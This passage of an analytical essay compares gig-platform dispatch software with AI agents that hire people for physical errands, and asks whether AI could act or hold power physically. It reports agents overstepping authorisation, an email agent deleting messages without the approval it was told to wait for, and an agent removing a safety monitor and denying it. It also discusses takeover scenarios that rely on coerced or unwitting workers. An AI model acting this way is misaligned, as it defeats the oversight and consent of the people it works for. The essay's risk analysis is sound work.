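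Some limits do apply to the agent. The list of goods that couriers may carry is a channel limit, which applies to anyone who places an order, whether a florist or an AI. DiDi's one-item task menu is a dispatcher limit. It comes from how engineers built one particular program, so it doesn't apply to an agent ordering through a platform.

| Question | Dispatch software | Autonomous agent | Type of limit |
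| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the goal? | People at the platform choose a quantity, such as delivery time | A user describes a goal in words, and the agent interprets it | Dispatcher |
| Where do tasks come from? | A fixed menu | The agent can invent them | Dispatcher |
| How far ahead does it plan? | One batch of jobs, or a short forecast | It can link many jobs over weeks | Dispatcher |
| What happens when a worker refuses? | The software tries someone else or drops the job | The agent can also ask why, raise the pay or change the task | Channel for the right to refuse, dispatcher for the response |
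| Whose identity and money does it use? | The platform's | Usually those of a user or business | Channel |
| What may couriers carry? | Goods the platform permits | The same goods, if it orders through the platform | Channel |
| Who is legally answerable? | The platform | Probably the account holder | Channel |
| Who can stop it? | The platform | The platform can block its orders, but someone else has to stop the agent | Channel for the orders only |

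### Rules for whoever places the order

The restricted-items list in DoorDash's *Merchant Platform* help pages rules out weapons, stolen goods, animals, cash, gift cards and any single item over 50 pounds. DoorDash can also refuse anything else it considers unsafe or inappropriate. An agent can't change this list, even if it has a good reason for its order.

DoorDash's *User Terms* for deliveries arranged through Meta's marketplace also require users to have a lawful purpose, forbid them to impersonate anyone or use another person's account, and allow them to send only the items they listed. DoorDash requires software companies that connect shops to its service to make those shops comply with the law and the restricted-items list. A firm selling an AI agent that books couriers for shops would probably have the same duty.

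The courier's right to decline is also part of the channel, and it continues after the courier accepts an order. DoorDash's policy, according to a copy on the Colorado labour department's website, lets couriers occasionally drop an accepted order if they cancel before collecting the goods. A courier who reaches the shop and doesn't like the look of the package can therefore leave without it.

Money is a simpler limit. At $5.58 per delivery, the price in Uber's example, an agent with $100 can book at most 17 deliveries, however clever its plan. This limit works even when nobody has anticipated what the agent might order.

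Legal responsibility is harder to assign. European law puts most of its duties on the platform, but those duties concern how the platform treats workers, not what a customer's agent orders. DoorDash's contract requires a business customer, its employees, agents, subcontractors and "your product itself" to obey the law. This would presumably include an AI agent that the business uses to place orders.

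*The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies agency law, the rules on acting for someone else, to the problem. It describes tasks passing down a chain of command in which both the user and the AI might count as agents. The chain is easy to follow if a user asks for a parcel and the AI books a courier, but it is much less clear who should be responsible for a task that the AI added and the user never wanted.

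DoorDash can stop an agent's orders by disabling the credentials it uses, but that doesn't switch the agent off. Someone also has to be able to stop the agent itself, which can be surprisingly hard. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to delete and wait for her approval. It had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, but on her real inbox it started deleting messages without her approval. The instruction to wait had apparently been lost when the agent condensed the larger volume of mail to fit its working memory. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

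Stopping the agent may not be enough for physical errands either, because a courier who has already accepted an order will keep driving unless somebody cancels it. DoorDash requires businesses to have a procedure for cancelled orders, but a person taking over from an agent would first need to know which orders it had placed.

All of these limits depend on the company that runs the channel. RentAHuman accepts tasks written in free text, and in February it appeared to do much less screening than DoorDash, so an agent using it would face weaker channel limits.

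### Why dispatch software is predictable

Channel limits restrict what couriers can carry and who pays, but they still allow a very wide range of errands. The errand that took Loletha Hall to William Brock's house, for example, was an ordinary package pickup. Present systems are predictable mostly because of the limits on the dispatcher.

When software has a fixed set of tasks, we can know what kind of thing will happen without being able to predict the details. It is hard to guess which driver Uber's software will send to which rider, but however it pairs ten drivers with ten riders, ten people get a ride. When an agent writes its own tasks, we have no list of them to read in advance.

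A narrow objective also makes failures easier to anticipate. The shrinking delivery deadlines in China were dangerous, but they came from taking speed, which the companies wanted, too far. Even from outside the companies, Sun Ping could suggest a cause because it was fairly obvious what the software measured. A program that sets delivery times may push riders too hard, but it has no way to take unrelated actions such as buying a restaurant.

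Dispatch software does plan ahead to some extent. Wang and Fielbaum simulated two standard methods for moving idle drivers around a city. The reactive method counts the requests that each zone has just lost and sends drivers to cover them with as little travel as possible. The anticipatory method uses a forecast. For each of the next *H* time intervals, it chooses how many drivers to move between zones and how many trips to serve, so as to maximise

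the sum of (*θ* × *fare* × *y*) − (*b* × *x*),

where *θ* is the platform's share of the fare, *y* is the number of passenger trips, *b* is the payment for moving a driver and *x* is the number of moves. The sum covers every pair of zones and every interval up to *H*.

Suppose the platform keeps 25% of a $16 fare, or $4, and pays a driver $3 to move. Ignoring any other trips the driver might get, the move is worth making only if the chance of a passenger at the other end is above 75%. The platform sends only the moves due now, then makes a new plan from the latest figures at the next planning time. The sum leaves out everything after the last interval, so a plan that loses money today to have more drivers next year scores no higher for it.

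The people who run a platform can have that reason. DoorDash, for example, can set its software to pay couriers more this month as part of a five-year plan. The software is predictable because people do the long-range planning, in meetings and budgets that regulators can ask about.

The same difference appears when people refuse a task. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation, a passenger request that one driver rejects goes to another, and the platform drops it after a fixed number of rejections. An agent may have no such rule and may keep pestering the same person, as Reece Rogers found on RentAHuman. But an agent can also ask a courier what is wrong, and if the courier says the shop has closed, it can save the next one a wasted trip.

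### A weather station in a community garden

Suppose a community garden gives an agent $400 and asks it to set up a weather station whose readings members can check from home. Nobody would object to this project, but it needs several people to do different things in the right order, and no dispatch system offers it as a service.

Buying the parts is the easiest step. The agent compares models, chooses one with a rain gauge, a wind sensor and a wireless link, and orders it online with a steel pole and a bag of concrete. If the order goes to Amazon, the company's software will direct a picker to the item, and the picker will spend perhaps ten seconds on it. Nobody has yet asked the agent any questions, though an assistant in a hardware shop might well have asked what the pole was for and whether the garden's wireless signal would reach it.

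A courier network can handle most of the delivery, and the agent can supply all the details the order needs. The concrete may be a problem because an 80-pound bag is over DoorDash's limit, so the shop would have to bring it in its own van. The courier then arrives at a locked gate with no doorbell and calls the number on the order. If the number belongs to one of the gardeners, that person may not know about the weather station.

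The agent also needs to know where the station should go. DoorDash's Tasks service includes photography, so if it operates in the area, a courier could photograph three or four possible spots. The agent could then rule out any spot under a tree, where leaves would keep rain out of the gauge.

Mounting the station requires open-ended hiring. Someone has to dig a hole, set a pole upright in concrete and bolt on the sensors, which is neither a delivery nor one of the jobs DoorDash advertises. The agent could look for a local handyman or post the task on RentAHuman.

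The person who comes to dig will probably ask who owns the land, whether there is a water pipe under it, and whether whoever grows the beans there knows about the hole. The station's manual won't have the answers, so the agent may have to go back to the garden's committee, which might have preferred to be consulted earlier. The delay is useful because digging is the part of the project that could damage something. A courier carrying a sealed box has much less reason to ask questions, and a worker who badly needs the money may decide not to.

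The agent can do some of the checking alone but needs a person for the rest. A photo will show that the station is standing, but not that the rain gauge works, so the agent can ask the worker to pour in a measured amount of water. If the gauge's opening is 200 square centimetres, each millimetre of rain puts 20 millilitres into it. Slowly pouring in 200 millilitres should register as 10 millimetres, and the agent can read the result online. The wind sensor is harder to test. The agent could compare its readings with those from the nearest official station, but that station may be on an open airfield, where the wind is stronger.

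DoorDash sees only one box going from a shop to a gate, and perhaps a few photographs. Only the agent and the garden's committee know the plan, though the handyman could probably guess most of it.

Suppose a branch of the garden's pear tree hangs over the best spot. If the agent pursues only accurate readings, it might hire someone to saw the branch off. DoorDash's dispatch software can't make that mistake, because hiring someone to cut a tree isn't one of the actions it can take. The agent doesn't have that limit, so it needs some other reason to leave the tree alone.

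### Limits that come from training

AI developers try to provide such reasons through training. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its public Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. The garden's agent was in that kind of situation, because nobody had told it anything about trees.

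OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses an earlier version of the Spec, distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Users and businesses can override defaults but not hard rules, which mostly forbid things like contributing to catastrophes or direct physical harm. Under the guidance on side effects, models should prefer reversible actions, keep them in proportion to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises. Cutting the branch would go against all of this advice. Asking the committee first would take a day or two.

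The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out several changes that matter for an agent that hires people. The model should not use delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction, so a ban on doing something also covers paying a person to do it. It should support attempts to correct it or shut it down. It should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that has never seen the garden could easily mistake the request for an exercise, even though a real person would be digging the hole. Mowshowitz is less happy that users can now override the guidance on controlling side effects.

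Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier than previous models did, for example by asking what something is for before starting to make it. Dispatch software does nothing comparable, and it would have no use for the reason behind an order.

Training models to refuse could matter a great deal when a harmful project consists of innocent-looking errands. A model that plans the project handles all the errands together, so its refusal would prevent all of them. Whether this protects anyone depends on how reliably the training works, and the evidence on that is mixed.

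Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each about one point in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models tested, also graded the answers. The share of answers that complied rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Many of the conversations tested less serious things than harmful requests, such as whether a model told to answer only in a single haiku would write three when a user asked, so the 13% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers that didn't comply is not the share of harmful requests it obeyed. The test left out agents taking actions and people deliberately trying to trick the model, which are the cases that matter most here. OpenAI has since released newer models.

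Anthropic's results are mixed too. Claude Opus 5 maintained a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones. In tests of Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

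Agents also sometimes do things nobody authorised, even when the request is harmless. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon ran thousands of tests in October 2026 and found that agents exceeded their users' authorisation in 19.2% of runs. If the garden's agent treated buying, delivery, mounting and checking as four separate runs, each with that chance of overstepping, the chance of at least one overstep would be 1 − 0.808^4, or about 57%. This estimate is probably too high for a weather station, since researchers have good reason to test situations where agents are likely to overstep. Most oversteps in a garden would also be minor, such as buying a more expensive pole.

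Other failures affect whether people can supervise an agent at all. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. One case doesn't show how often this happens. The overall picture is somewhat more reassuring for Anthropic's strongest public model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the company that the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, is still "low".

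OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and training can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. This last problem is the most worrying for physical work, because every garden is a little different from the training examples.

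Dispatch software with a fixed task menu can't assign a task that isn't on the menu. DiDi's software, for example, never sends drivers to dig holes, even in gardens it hasn't encountered before. Training can make a bad action rare, but it can't guarantee that the action never happens. The fixed menu provides that guarantee by making the software useless for most purposes, such as setting up a weather station.

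The garden committee can still enforce some of the agent's limits from outside the agent. Yue instructed the agent to wait for approval, but it apparently lost that instruction. A prepaid card with $400 on it would limit the agent's spending to $400 even if it forgot its instructions. The committee could also keep control of payments for labour, so that nobody starts digging until a member who knows the water pipe's location has read the job description.

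## Does dispatch software refute the claim that AI cannot act physically?

The claim that AI can't act physically has at least three forms, and dispatch software is good evidence against only one. The weak form is that software has no physical effect without robots. The middle form is that software can't get people to carry out a physical plan that no person specified. The strong form is that software can't build physical power and keep it when people oppose it.

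A delivery app refutes the weak form of the claim that AI cannot act physically, but not the strong form, because a delivery app could never hold territory.

### Physical effects without robots

In the earlier example with two Uber drivers and two riders, raising one estimated driving time from three minutes to eight makes the software assign each driver to the other rider. Changing that one number puts two cars on different streets, although nobody at Uber decided to move them.

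The objection that the drivers, not the software, moved the cars would also apply to a general, who doesn't drive the tanks. *Memetic Judo #2*, a list of answers to people who don't worry about an AI without a body, credits Karl von Wendt with a similar comparison. If an AI couldn't change the world without a body, then neither could a human dictator, who can't invade another country alone.

That answers the weak form of the claim but is less useful against the strong form, because a dictator usually has police to punish people who disobey, and dictators have fallen when their soldiers stopped following orders. Uber can stop offering a driver work, but it has no one to physically force the driver to obey.

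Few careful sceptics hold the weak form of the claim. Mueller's objection is about who would keep an AI's power supply and machines running, and it doesn't depend on the weak form.

### Plans that no person specified

Uber, DoorDash and Amazon provide little evidence about the middle form of the claim, because people at those companies decided what kinds of task the software could issue. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco is more relevant, because the AI agent Luna chose what kind of shop it would be and whom to hire.

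If "open a shop and make a profit" is already a plan and Luna only filled in the details, then a human manager with the same instructions wouldn't have planned anything either. The middle form of the claim is therefore probably false for a small, lawful project with a company behind it. One shop with two employees is weak evidence for anything larger. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the researcher Damon Binder compares watching Anthropic's Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand, though he expects AI to get much better.

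RentAHuman is weaker evidence against the claim than its slogans suggest. Chris Brenner, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told The Debrief that agents on the site appear to hire people on instructions from human operators, who also supply the money. If that is true of most tasks there, a person specified the plan, and those tasks do not refute the middle form of the claim. Who supplies the money matters less here, since an employee spending a company's money can still come up with the idea, but it does give the operator some control, because the operator can stop paying.

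The computer scientist Michael Wellman told the same outlet that RentAHuman doesn't seem markedly different from sites like TaskRabbit and Upwork. This makes the site less remarkable, but it also suggests that an agent could hire people without it.

Researchers could test the middle form by giving agents a vague goal and a small budget, as in the garden weather station example, and counting how many steps a person had to suggest. Fifty projects at $400 each would cost only $20,000 plus the researchers' time. The results would be limited to harmless projects, but they would be much better evidence than one shop.

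### The company acts, not the program

Some writers use gig work as evidence of the power of companies rather than of AI. Jacobin's *Who Wants to Rent a Human?* (2026) argues that software which directs workers gives existing elites a more efficient way to command them. Uber and DoorDash already use algorithms to coordinate work, and a post on the blog Daily Planet predicts that future workers will feel that an artificial agent is giving them orders while, in practice, the owners of capital gain more control.

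This seems right about who is responsible. The Dutch regulator fined Uber, not the program that suspended the drivers. It is also right that the program's ability to direct drivers comes from the company. Without Uber's money and contracts, drivers would have no reason to read the matching algorithm's messages.

But a company can be responsible for something it didn't choose or even notice. If Sun Ping is right about China's delivery deadlines, managers chose the fines, and the software learned to set shorter deadlines for riders who feared being fined. Saying that the company acts is reassuring about AI only if the company knows what its software is doing and would stop it if it went wrong. Both conditions are less likely to hold when an agent orders errands through a business's account.

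Cloaking Inequity's *Rent-a-Human, When AI Becomes (Almost) Everyone's Boss* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same apps. It treats Uber Eats and Lyft as the beginning of a system in which AI also assigns manual, creative and even political work. It argues that an AI wouldn't need to know workers personally, because their data and need for money would be enough.

That extrapolation overlooks some difficulties. Dispatch software suits rides and meals because the task is nearly the same every time and a phone's location shows whether the driver went. Fixing a roof or persuading a neighbour to vote is less uniform and harder to check. RentAHuman removed the fixed menu of tasks, and very few tasks were completed in its first weeks. Agents may get better at describing and checking unusual jobs, but the success of delivery apps isn't much evidence that they will.

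### Trust in a known firm

Drivers follow Uber's instructions because they expect Uber to pay them, and because they could complain to someone if it didn't. They would have neither reason to follow an anonymous AI's instructions. Felix Johnson, one of the people Luna hired, was wary of AI recruitment scams, and the truck drivers in Xu and colleagues' experiment engaged less with a chatbot when it disclosed that it was one.

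This reply explains much of why workers obey in these cases. Its weakness is that workers trust the platform, but the instruction may come from one of its customers. A courier will collect a parcel for a customer they have never heard of because DoorDash handles the payment. *Memetic Judo #2* lists other people who could work for an AI without knowing it, such as remote freelancers, firms that take outsourced work and employees of a company the AI secretly controls.

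But borrowing trust this way leaves a trail of accounts and payments that grows with every order, and employees of a front company may want to know who owns it. The reply therefore offers little reassurance about a single bad order, but much more about a long campaign.

### Routine obedience and harmful requests

The 94% compliance of Alibaba's packers is almost no evidence of how many people would help hurt someone, so the dispatch argument is flawed if it equates the two.

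However, a harmful plan can work without anyone obeying a harmful instruction, because workers often can't see what a job is for. The scammers who sent Loletha Hall to William Brock's door only needed her to run one routine errand.

One case shows that such orders are possible, but not how often they happen. Although Uber handles about 45 million trips a day, we can't infer from a single known case that they are extremely rare, since that case became known only because someone died. If a driver collects an envelope of cash from a frightened pensioner and leaves, there may be no news story, and the driver may never find out it was a scam. We also don't know how many bad orders platforms block, or how many drivers turn back because something seems wrong.

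The case also shows a weakness in using people who don't know the plan. The scammers could place the order, but they had no control over what happened once Hall arrived. She couldn't reassure Brock or recognise the danger, because she knew nothing about the calls. A longer plan would have more moments when workers needed to understand its purpose to know what to do, and without that understanding they would improvise or leave.

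Hiding a task's purpose from the people doing it helps most with fetching and carrying, and much less with holding power against people who object. A courier can carry a part without knowing what it is for, but the people who assemble the machine will probably work it out, and guards have to know whom they are keeping out.

### Noticing, refusing and switching off

People can also stop when they notice a pattern, but if an agent spreads its errands over several workers and platforms, there might be no one who knows about all of them.

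Once someone notices, refusals can spread quickly, because a public warning gives everyone the same reason to refuse at the same time. Suppose a warning cuts the share of couriers who would accept an errand from 50% to 1%. If the errand is offered to ten couriers, at least one would almost always accept before the warning, but less than 10% of the time afterwards.

An agent that could ask 700 people would still almost certainly find one willing person. Warnings are therefore much better at stopping a plan that needs hundreds of willing people than a plan that needs only one courier.

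The argument that "we can always turn it off" works well against a rogue customer, but less well when the fault is in dispatch software that a city relies on. DoorDash can disable one customer's account with almost no effect on anyone else. Shutting down the dispatch software would stop millions of deliveries, including some of medicine and groceries. The company could instead roll back to an earlier version, but managers would first have to agree that something was wrong.

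### Forethought's tenfold estimate

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how much more people could produce if advanced AI directed them. The title refers to a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The first of the loop's three stages is AI-directed human labour, followed by fully autonomous factories and then nanotechnology.

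In this first stage, workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and give advice as they worked. The AI could also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and coordinate large projects by adjusting the plan as people finished their parts. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come first because it requires only that AI think better, not that robots improve. They don't claim that it would be good for the workers, and say that workers might lose some freedom.

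The estimate multiplies three guesses.

| Source of the gain | Guess | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More productive workers | 2x | Two studies that imply the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3x | Three papers that imply top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2x | No study; the note assumes that many office workers switch to manual work |

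The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. They call the work a "rough research note", shared for feedback, and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Their caution is fair, because the possible gain ranges from 2.7 times to about 14 times. The lower figure is 1.6 × 1.7, which uses the low end of each range and no extra workers. The higher figure is 1.9 × 3.7 × 2, which uses the high end.

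The figure for individual workers is based on people three standard deviations above the mean, or about the top one in 740 on a bell curve. An AI in an earpiece might teach an average bricklayer a top bricklayer's methods, but not give them the same strength or steadiness. For firms, the note uses two standard deviations instead of three because AI couldn't quickly replace old equipment. Multiplying the two gains may also count part of the gain twice, since top firms produce more partly because they have better workers.

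Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether its estimate was too high or too low. David Manheim thought the bell curve made it too low, because a few workers may be many times better than the rest. Benjamin Todd replied that studies usually find a bell curve in output, except in some elite knowledge work. Todd's answer seems more persuasive for manual labour, since no bricklayer works fifty times as fast as another.

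The third guess looks weakest. One reader pointed out that manual workers far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, and that many people who lost office jobs might prefer living on benefits to working on a building site. If, say, 70% of workers are manual, moving the rest into manual work would increase the manual workforce by only 43%. A rich country with many office workers could come closer to doubling its manual workforce.

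Another reader asked why an AI would instruct people when it could repurpose existing factories and drones, especially as nobody can micromanage a person. Dispatch software suggests that people are easier to put to work, since a new courier can start with a phone and a car, while machines need programming and maintenance. But the field experiments give some support to the objection about micromanagement, because workers ignored advice that required effort or cost them money.

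Speed also rose much less in the two Alibaba trials, by at most about 18%. Neither trial involved an AI coach, so they don't rule out a doubling. Software in Amazon's warehouses already times each item and chooses the next one, so AI direction may have less left to improve there, and some of the remaining gains in speed might come with more injuries.

In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill still treat AI-directed human labour as the first phase. A listener argues in a comment that an AI might work out what it takes to make a chair without knowing what pay would persuade a particular person to drive for Uber or dig a trench. Uber learns something about this by making drivers repeated offers, but mostly for one kind of job.

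In Binder's analysis, explosive growth comes from robots instead. He assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work, and uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. During the transition, overall production would take several years to double, and more people might move into factory work. This is compatible with people doing much of the early work, but it does not support a quick tenfold gain from directing them better.

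A user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but do little to show how likely it is. The same is true of Forethought's note. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is working out how hard it would be for AI to develop physical technology. Until more people work on this, a few rough calculations will have more influence than they deserve.

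### Holding power when people object

Even a tenfold rise in output wouldn't refute the strong form of the claim if the workers could still walk out. To hold power against opposition, an AI would have to keep enough people working for it or stop depending on them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could survive without people. Cotra's test is whether AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if a plague killed everyone, which would mean running mines, power plants and chip factories. She thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty, because machines in the physical world tend to spread slowly. He once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company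 he had visited was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

They agree that there could in theory be an earlier stage in which an AI runs a society through people with cameras and earpieces who do what it tells them. Lee doesn't think people would put up with it. Amazon's warehouses are some evidence against him, since hundreds of thousands of people there accept a new instruction every few seconds for a wage. But they can go home after the shift, look for another job, and vote for the governments that regulate Amazon, so tolerating the work doesn't mean they have agreed to be ruled by their employer.

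Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people would be needed. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions, and thinks the number could fall to thousands as machines take over most physical work. She argues that a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough. If one in a thousand of Uber's 9.7 million drivers and couriers were willing, that would be 9,700 people.

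Lee answers that the remaining jobs would be scattered. If a machine at a mine in Chile needs a person, that person has to be in Chile and know the machine. Willing drivers spread over dozens of countries wouldn't help much with that, and few of them could repair a chip factory. He thinks even the earpiece society would need tens of millions of people.

Robots probably can't remove this dependence soon. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that the supply of one precision part currently limits production to roughly 500,000 a year. That limit is about 5% of the number of people who work through Uber. But production has been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach the limit in two and a half years. Epoch AI also expects the limit to rise. These figures cover only humanoids, and most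 useful robots won't look like people.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, from Binder's series, estimates which jobs would still require manual work in an economy devoted to building more machines. Over half of the tasks would be unnecessary or could be done remotely, and about a third would need movement and dexterity. Repair and maintenance make up 18% of that manual work, or about 6% of all tasks, and are especially hard to automate because every breakdown is a little different.

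Binder argues that leftover tasks like these wouldn't slow growth much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people who had lost their jobs could help with the remaining tasks. That may be right about growth, but it assumes that the people doing the remaining tasks keep working. If they refuse together, the automated tasks may soon stop too.
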